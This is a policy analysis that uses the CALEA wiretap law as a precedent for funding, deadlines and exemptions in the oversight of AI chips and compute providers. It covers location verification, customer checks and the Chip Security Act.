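Lost sales could cost such a company more than the paperwork does. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China. If a provider has to drop a large Chinese customer, a grant for compliance software would not replace the lost income.

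The Commerce Department had proposed a broader identity check in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers could have sought an exemption from the identity rules if they ran an approved program to deter abuse. The department did not finalize the proposal before the Biden administration ended. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training-run reports, though the identity checks rested on an earlier order he had signed in 2021.

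### Government money

The case for public funding is that the public benefits. A cloud company gains little from proving that its customers are not training a dangerous model, just as a telephone company gained little from a working wiretap. Voters can also see what the oversight costs if it is funded by a public appropriation, an argument EFF made in 1994. And if a new rule makes a company modify machines it bought under the old rules, the company has some claim to compensation on grounds of fairness.

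Inability to pay is a weak argument for subsidizing oversight capabilities in AI infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). CALEA's $500 million is less than 0.06 percent of that, or about 0.12 percent after adjusting for inflation since 1994. Without that adjustment, it is also less than three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

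These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic mostly buys computing from others and the commitments will fall due over several years. The company also had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so its large revenue does not mean it has spare cash. But a cost this small relative to the purchase would hardly affect a company's decision to build a data center, and the companies receiving the $895 billion can include compliance in their prices.

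Under CALEA, the prospect of public money gave carriers a reason to wait, and the FBI spent most of the fund on licenses before it knew what activation would cost. The FBI's later fixed price per switch, based on a close look at one carrier's costs, worked much better.

Public money would make more sense for work that companies have little reason to do well. One example is an independent laboratory that tries to fool location checks, since a chipmaker has mixed incentives to find flaws in its own product. Under CALEA, the FBI did not test the switches it paid Verizon and BellSouth to activate. The government also needs enough staff to use what it collects. Ten more employees may be enough to process licenses, but they could not investigate many alarms from millions of chips.

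### Chipmakers

The strongest reason to make chipmakers pay for design is that they can design a security feature once and include it in every chip. GAO's Edwards made the same point about telephone equipment in 1994. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so the government would also deal with fewer firms than if it negotiated with every data center.

For exports, the government can offer companies permission to sell instead of a subsidy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials would not have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. Huizenga's text similarly calls for the Secretary to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts,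 which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval.

The arrangement works only if officials approve more sales. A chipmaker that pays for tracking and then faces the same restrictions has gained nothing, and buyers might prefer a Chinese chip that does not report its location. The bill allows the Secretary to waive its requirements over foreign competition, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. These strict conditions are probably right, since companies would otherwise have a reason to describe every cost as a threat to competitiveness.

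If the chipmaker pays, it has a reason to keep design costs low, but also to build the weakest location check that regulators will accept. Berman of EFF similarly worried that carriers would save money at the expense of customers' privacy. The government should therefore specify how well the check has to work, including against someone who tampers with the chip, and let the chipmaker find the cheapest way to meet that specification.

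CALEA let manufacturers charge for their work, and the FBI could buy software for Nortel's switches only from Nortel, which makes the law a less encouraging precedent than it looks. Nvidia would be in a similar position if the government offered to buy location software for its chips. Nvidia now gives that software away under pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department, and the government would be unwise to start paying for it.

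Even when the software is free, it gives customers' main supplier more power over them. Cloud companies reportedly have to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A government that relies on such a program should make sure that the chipmaker cannot use the data to favor some customers, and that providers can use another company's tool if it works as well.

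### Compute providers

The compute provider has to be involved in identity checks and training-run reports because it signs the contract with the customer and measures the customer's use. It can also decide whether to automate the work or hire an outside company. If it pays for the work itself, it will look for savings that a regulator would miss.

CALEA's history suggests that large companies can comply without a grant for every installation. The five wireline carriers in the 2006 audit reported full compliance on their newer switches, and the free software was the only help they received for those.

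Small companies are a different matter. Suppose that a provider needs $1 million a year for lawyers, screening software and two or three specialists, whatever its size. Suppose also that it rents out each chip for $2 an hour and keeps it busy 70 percent of the time:

| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $12.3 million | $1.23 billion |
| Cost of checks | $1 million | $1 million |
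| Share of revenue | 8.2% | 0.08% |

These figures are invented, and a large provider would probably have more customers to check. But even if it spent ten times as much, the cost would be only 0.8 percent of its revenue. A rule with large fixed costs would therefore help the biggest cloud companies against their smaller rivals.

Exempting small providers would encourage smugglers to use them. A threshold based on how much computing a customer rents is better than one based on the provider's size, as long as someone can detect customers who split their orders among several companies. The November 2026 rule partly takes this approach because its threshold counts the computing that goes to restricted customers, but a provider still has to find out which of its customers are restricted.

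Shared services would help small compute providers more than exemptions would. Small carriers could hire outside companies to run CALEA wiretaps, and small compute providers could likewise share a screening service or a database of corporate owners. Regulators should not repeat the FCC's refusal to accept joint section 109(b) petitions. If fifty providers use the same chips and software, one technical review should be enough for all of them.

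Rudometkin complained to Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now have to go through another time-consuming layer of compliance. Sharing would not remove this burden, but if the government accepted an earlier check for a fixed period, it could save these companies money while still examining new customers.

### Customers

Customers will pay much of the cost of oversight capabilities, whichever company receives the bill. One advantage of charging them openly is that the fee can rise with the amount of computing they use. The largest training runs are the main reason for reporting requirements, so it is fair for the companies behind them to pay more than a hospital that rents a few chips.

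A levy of only 0.06 percent on $895 billion of computing would raise about $537 million, slightly more than the entire CALEA fund. The FCC feared that a telephone surcharge would weaken companies' incentive to control costs. A levy on computing could avoid this if it paid fixed rates for public testing and for services shared by small providers, instead of refunding whatever each company spent.

An American levy would still put American providers at a small disadvantage. At 0.06 percent, few customers would move abroad to avoid it, since differences in electricity prices matter far more. Intrusive identity checks could drive away more customers, especially those with trade secrets to protect. Customers gain less by moving abroad if the same rules apply to foreign data centers that use American chips, as the November 2026 rule does.

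The government is also a kind of customer when it requests a particular record or inspection. Experience with CALEA suggests that it should pay only what that request costs. High wiretap fees discouraged some police agencies from using a capability that already existed, and a regulator with a small budget might likewise stop making requests if each one cost thousands of dollars.

If providers answer requests for free, an agency may demand far more data than it can read. A modest fee per request would discourage this. The fee schedule should be public and exclude the cost of building the system. The Sprint case showed how hard such costs are to spot on an invoice.

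### Emergency calls and Huawei equipment

Two other American mandates on telephone companies provide a check on these conclusions, one paid for mostly by carriers and the other mostly by the government.

In 1996 the FCC required mobile carriers to tell emergency call centers where a caller was. The duty applied only if the call center had asked for the service and could use the data, and if there was a way to recover the costs. The last condition worked much like CALEA's exemption for older switches, since a carrier without a source of reimbursement did not have to act. In November 1999 the FCC dropped that condition for carriers' own costs, having concluded that arguments over cost recovery were delaying the service. It reasoned that carriers could recover those costs through their prices, which it did not regulate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2001.

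The FCC could make this change because it had written the condition itself, whereas only Congress could have removed CALEA's exemption, which was in the statute. The FCC also kept the requirement that call centers have a way to cover their own costs. This was sensible because a caller's location is useless to a call center that cannot display it. Police agencies that could not afford to receive CALEA wiretaps had the same problem.

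States pay for much of the 911 system with fees on telephone bills. The FCC's annual reports to Congress have repeatedly listed states, including New York and New Jersey, that spent some of this money on other things. A levy on computing would need legal limits on how the money is spent, and probably an outside audit.

The second mandate concerned equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that American officials considered a security risk. Congress created a program to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing it. In September 2020 carriers told the FCC that this would cost about $1.8 billion. That December Congress provided $1.9 billion and widened the program to carriers with up to 10 million customers. By July 2022 the FCC had approved about $4.98 billion in costs, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion.

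The FCC gave priority to carriers with 2 million or fewer customers, but even they initially received only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it with the proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies.

| Mandate | Who paid carriers' costs | What happened with the money |
|---|---|---|
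| CALEA | The government for older switches, if it chose to; carriers for newer ones | The FBI spent 90 percent of the fund on licenses, and carriers could wait for it to pay for activation |
| Emergency-call location | Carriers after 1999, although states could still help | The duty no longer depended on reimbursement, but call centers still needed money |
| Huawei and ZTE removal | The government, for smaller carriers | The first appropriation covered 38 percent of approved costs |

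The Huawei program had a stronger case for a subsidy than most AI oversight would. Rural carriers had to tear out working equipment they had bought legally, and many had few customers to share the cost. But the program's estimated cost nearly tripled, partly because Congress had made more carriers eligible. Carriers also had to start work without knowing whether they would be repaid in full. If the government promises to pay for AI oversight, it should get firm prices from a sample of companies before it sets the budget.

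A provider that installs free location software is much closer to the mobile companies of 1999. It can absorb the cost or pass it on, and a promise of reimbursement would mainly give it a reason to wait. But if a rule required hardware-backed proof from chips that lack the necessary features, the chips' owners would have a claim to compensation much like that of the rural carriers. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, six times the CALEA fund.

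## How quickly such capabilities could reach AI data centers

Some oversight of AI computing could begin within months because it needs only new procedures or software that already exists. Anything that depends on a new chip design would probably take two to four years to reach its first data center. CALEA's four-year deadline was too short for telephone switches, but data centers add new equipment much faster than telephone companies did.

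### Lead times

| What has to change | Example | Likely lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company procedures | Checking who rents the chips | Days to three months | The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule |
| Software on recent chips | Location check with a signed record from the chip | Six months to a year | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Software on older chips | Location check without the signed record | Six months to a year, but easier to fake | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
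| Chip design | Tamper-resistant hardware that limits how someone can use the chip | Two to four years | Nvidia's release cycle; a rough estimate |

Procedures are the quickest to change. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Foreign data centers that already supplied more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to comply, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

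Nvidia can impose requirements just as fast, because neoclouds that depend on its scarce chips have little choice but to accept them. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, writes that the company now wants a list of a neocloud's customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips.

These checks are quick because nobody has to build anything, but they are fairly weak. A front company can fill in an ownership form, and the form doesn't show what the customer runs on the chips.

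Software takes longer. In late 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing an opt-in service to monitor its data-center chips. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds that November but gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). So Nvidia took about half a year to go from announcement to general release, and another half year to announce the requirement. It had started work before the first announcement, so a company starting from nothing would need longer.

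According to Nvidia's description of the general release, the service works like this:

1. The data center's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change how the server is set up.
3. On newer chips, the agent also collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip.
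4. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. It does this daily or on demand.

Steps 3 and 4 work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, but does not offer the signed check for it. A rule that required signed proof could therefore exclude or exempt many chips still in heavy use. When Nvidia first announced the service, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Blackwell chips have more advanced verification logic than Hopper.

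Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, which is the check's main purpose, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city.

Fleet Intelligence is available, but it probably covers only about 1 percent of the world's AI chips. In November 2026 it covered just over 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips had already reached the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The percentage is rough because the first figure counts chips and the second measures computing power.

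A smuggler would not install the agent. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, so it cannot make a chip without the agent report its location. The software mostly helps honest customers prove where their chips are, which lets officials concentrate on the rest. Someone still has to visit suspicious sites, and Nvidia says it will keep doing its own checks at customers' premises after delivery.

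New chip designs are the slowest route. Researchers use the term *hardware-enabled mechanism* for a function built into a chip that verifies or restricts how someone uses it, such as a limit on how many chips a customer can connect for a large training run. Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and as of October 2026 it had recently started shipping Rubin, according to Epoch AI. Because generations are about two years apart, the first compliant chip would ship two to four years after a new requirement, depending on whether the requirement came in time for the next design. A company could be quicker if it adapted security features it already has, and slower if the chip had to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

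### What the bills allow

The Chip Security Act has become less demanding on both time and method. The U.S. Senate bill introduced in May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips be "outfitted with" location verification before export. A July replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which makes it easier to use methods outside the chip, such as inspections. The House committee later approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

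Nvidia's schedule is a rough test of the two deadlines. If Congress had passed the Senate bill as soon as it was introduced, the 180-day deadline would have fallen in November 2025, about six months before Fleet Intelligence became generally available. A one-year deadline would have fallen in the same month as the release. Nvidia might have worked faster under a legal duty, but the comparison suggests that the House was right to allow more time.

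Meeting a deadline is easier now that the software exists. If Congress includes the one-year period in its annual defense bill and the president signs it in December 2026, the requirement would begin by December 2027. That looks achievable for Nvidia's recent chips. Neither deadline would leave enough time to design a new chip, but none is needed, because Huizenga's version of the bill does not let the Secretary require physical changes for location checks.

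The Commerce Department could be slower than the chipmakers. It has to analyze the options, write the rules and hire staff in the same year. Under CALEA, the government took 20 months just to publish its detailed requirements. If the department falls behind, it may have to accept whatever exporters can provide by the deadline. The easiest evidence to produce quickly is a company's own attestation, which is also the easiest to get wrong or falsify.

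A second bill due to join the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports. If Congress enacted both bills together and the location checks began after a year, officials would have about six months of results before they could first consider lifting the ban.

### How much computing power would be exempt

CALEA exempted equipment that was already in service, and a rule for AI chips might do the same. A simple model shows how much difference this would make. Suppose that:

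- the world's installed AI computing power doubles every *d* months;
- every new chip complies from month *L* onward, where month 0 is enactment;
- nobody retires a chip.

Everything installed before month *L* is exempt. At any later month *t*, the exempt share of all installed computing power is

2^(−(*t* − *L*)/*d*)

With *d* = 10 and *L* = 12, for example, the exempt share after 36 months is 2^(−2.4), or about 19 percent.

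Ten months is somewhat out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The model requires total installed computing power rather than sales, but the two grow at the same rate if sales growth stays steady for long enough. The two rates do seem to be close, since in November Epoch AI put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which is a doubling every 8.7 months.

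Growth has been faster in the recent past. Epoch AI estimated that the installed total tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 7.6 months. Sales may also slow down further, as they already did after 2023. Nine months is a reasonable middle figure, and it gives these exempt shares:

| Lead time before new chips comply | After 24 months | After 36 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
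| 6 months | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 24 months | 100% | 40% | 16% |
| 36 months | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Every additional nine months of lead time doubles the exempt share at any later date. The share also depends on how quickly computing power doubles. With a lead time of 12 months, the exempt share after 36 months would be 9 percent if computing power doubled every seven months, and 40 percent if it doubled every 18 months.

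The model describes a rule that covers every new chip in the world. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, so it would not apply to chips in American data centers, even new ones. The model also assumes that manufacturers stop selling chips that don't comply. If a rule applied only to new designs, older designs could stay on the market for years. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips falls below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction.

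Leaving out retirements makes the exempt share slightly too high. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, so some exempt chips would be retired within the period in the table. The omission matters less than it would for telephone switches, because newer chips would soon outnumber the old ones even without retirements.

### Why a small share could still matter

A falling exempt share can give a false sense of security, because the exempt chips keep working. In the model with a 12-month lead time, the exempt stock ends up 2.5 times as large as the total installed stock at enactment. If 15 million H100-equivalents were already installed at enactment, about 38 million would end up exempt.

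For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, then the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, about 145,000 H100s could repeat the run in 100 days. Those chips would make up less than half a percent of the exempt stock in the example. No single owner could easily collect that many, but several large cloud companies would already have them.

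Better algorithms let the same chips do more over time. If the computing needed for a training run that produces a dangerous capability halves every year, the exempt chips can do four times as many such runs at month 36 as at month 12, even though the exempt share in the model falls from 100 percent to 16 percent. A regulator who tracked only that share would wrongly think that the problem was shrinking.

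Owners may also resell old chips. A chip that is no longer worth the electricity it uses in an expensive data center could still appeal to a buyer who can't legally get a new one. The Chip Security Act partly addresses this because it also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. CALEA had no similar problem because criminals had little use for old telephone switches.

An exemption for existing chips therefore matters little after three years if the aim is to know where most of the world's new computing power is going. But exempting even 4 percent is far too much if officials want to stop one determined group from training a model of a given size. They would then need to find and register the largest groups of existing chips, which they could do through procedures instead of waiting for the chips to be replaced.

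### Wireless networks as the closer comparison

About nine years after CALEA's cutoff, 80 percent of wireline switches but only 15 percent of wireless ones dated from before it. In the model, these figures give an effective doubling time of about 28 years for wireline and 39 months for wireless. These doubling times count replacement as well as expansion, so they are not true growth rates, but they allow all three industries to be compared. AI computing, with a doubling time of nine months, is growing about four times as fast as wireless networks were. The share of AI computing on older chips would fall to 15 percent about two years after new chips began to comply.

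Wireless also resembles AI computing in that customers moved to the newer networks without a government order. AI companies likewise want the latest chips because those chips do more work per unit of electricity.

A fast-growing industry replaces old equipment quickly, but it also creates new gaps. Some wireless companies, for example, launched push-to-talk before they could wiretap it. The equivalent in AI computing would be a new kind of chip, or a new way of renting computing power, that the location software does not support.

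### Choosing a deadline

CALEA went through several kinds of deadline, so its history is a useful guide to what each one might do for AI computing.

| Deadline design | Use under CALEA | What it would prevent | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The original 1998 date, and May 2007 for internet providers | Companies gaining time by arguing over a standard | Tools built in haste, or compliance on paper only |
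| A period that starts when someone publishes a standard | The FCC's June 2000 date for the J-Standard | A duty to build something that nobody has specified | Delay by anyone who can prolong the negotiations |
| Stages by capability | Separate dates for the J-Standard, the punch list and packet-mode | One disputed feature holding up the rest | Companies waiting so that they can install everything together |
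| Stages by provider size | None; the FCC refused small internet providers a later date | Small companies having to comply before affordable products exist | Smugglers moving to whoever has the most time left |
| Extensions without a limit | Section 107(c), as the FCC applied it | Penalties for a company whose supplier is late | A deadline that never arrives |
| Extensions with a limit | Each extension had a limit of two years, but the number did not | The same penalties, for a known period | Companies having to stop sales or install a tool that isn't ready |

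A fixed deadline works best for procedures, because nothing has to be invented first. The November 2026 rule sets one, and 90 days seems long enough for a provider to find out who its large customers are. For software, a deadline counted from the publication of a standard is fairer, but the law needs a fallback in case the standard is late. The telecommunications industry took about three years after CALEA's enactment to publish the J-Standard, and AI computing power would grow 16-fold in that time at the current rate. Congress could give the AI industry, say, nine months to agree on a standard, after which the Commerce Department's own specification would apply.

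Introducing capabilities in stages would suit AI data centers better than it suited telephone networks. A data center can update an agent with its ordinary software tools, so it has less reason than a carrier had to wait and install everything at once. For example, a location check could come first, and signed proof of what a chip is running could follow once engineers had tested it.

Whether to begin with large or small providers depends on the purpose. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a rule for reporting large training runs could start with those five and the companies that rent from them. A rule to prevent smuggling should start with smaller foreign companies, which are more likely to be the weak point. Nvidia has sensibly started its location requirement with foreign neoclouds.

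Extensions need the tightest control. In the model, a single two-year extension of the kind CALEA allowed, if applied to everyone, would lengthen the lead time from 12 months to 36 and raise the exempt share after 48 months from 6 percent to 40 percent. When growth is this fast, a delay that was tolerable in a telephone network would be very harmful in a data center.

A ban on extensions would be too strict, because a small exporter cannot fix its supplier's software. A better rule would allow one extension of up to six months for a particular product, if the supplier confirmed the problem in writing. The exporter would have to arrange inspections of the chips during the extension. The inspections would keep some oversight in place, and their cost would give the exporter a reason to finish early.

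### The danger of building in haste

Opponents of the Chip Security Act raise a serious security concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems they power, and could harm allied countries that rely on American technology.

A tool that could shut down chips remotely would be extremely dangerous if misused, and Huizenga's text rightly does not let the Secretary require one. A tool that only reads information is much safer. Nvidia has also published its agent's source code, so outsiders can check it for flaws and see what it collects.

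Even a read-only system would be valuable to spies because it would hold a central record of where companies keep their chips and how heavily they use them. Telephone companies have already had sensitive records stolen. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several carriers and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

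Haste could also produce tools that are secure but don't work properly, like some of the wiretap products the FBI tested. If a location check set off frequent false alarms, officials might learn to ignore real ones.

A short period of independent testing would be worth the delay, because it would help show whether a customer can fake the result of the location check. If a laboratory had three months to attack the check before it became mandatory, and this extended the lead time from 12 months to 15, the exempt share after 36 months would rise only from 16 percent to 20 percent. The delay could be even shorter if Nvidia submitted its existing software now, while the Commerce Department is still writing the rules.

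A hurried system could also damage foreign customers' trust. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning over its verification functions. China has its own reasons to object to American tracking, but a serious flaw in the system would give other countries a better reason to buy from other suppliers.

### Where the comparison may mislead

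AI oversight could arrive faster than CALEA compliance did, mainly because fewer companies hold the equipment. CALEA applied to thousands of carriers, each with its own network, while five companies hold most AI computing power. The small number of chipmakers matters less. Epoch AI attributes more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's, but a few manufacturers also dominated telephone equipment, and CALEA was still delayed.

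The mix of suppliers may also change before a deadline arrives. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A timetable based on Nvidia's software would be too optimistic for a company that has not started developing its own. If the rule gave that company more time, buyers who wanted to avoid tracking could choose its chips.

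Software updates are the best reason to expect faster deployment than under CALEA. A manufacturer can release one agent for many data centers, whereas wiretap solutions differed by carrier and by switch manufacturer. But operators have to install the update, and the owner of an exempt chip could decline. A data center that never connects to an outside network could not use a cloud-based check.

The comparison with CALEA is weakest on what the government is asking for. Wiretaps were well understood in 1994, but it still took until 2002 to settle which features CALEA required. A location check is similarly easy to define, but a rule about dangerous training runs is not, because the amount of computing that makes a run dangerous keeps changing.

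Prices give some idea of how quickly AI is changing. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall more than 6,000-fold in four years. If an engineer built today's threshold into a chip that shipped four years from now, the threshold would almost certainly be wrong.

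Chip designers should therefore put only the stable functions into hardware, such as a secret key that proves the chip's identity and a way to sign measurements. Regulators could set the thresholds for restricting training runs in rules and software that they can revise every year. Chipmakers could start on the hardware now, before governments agree on those thresholds.
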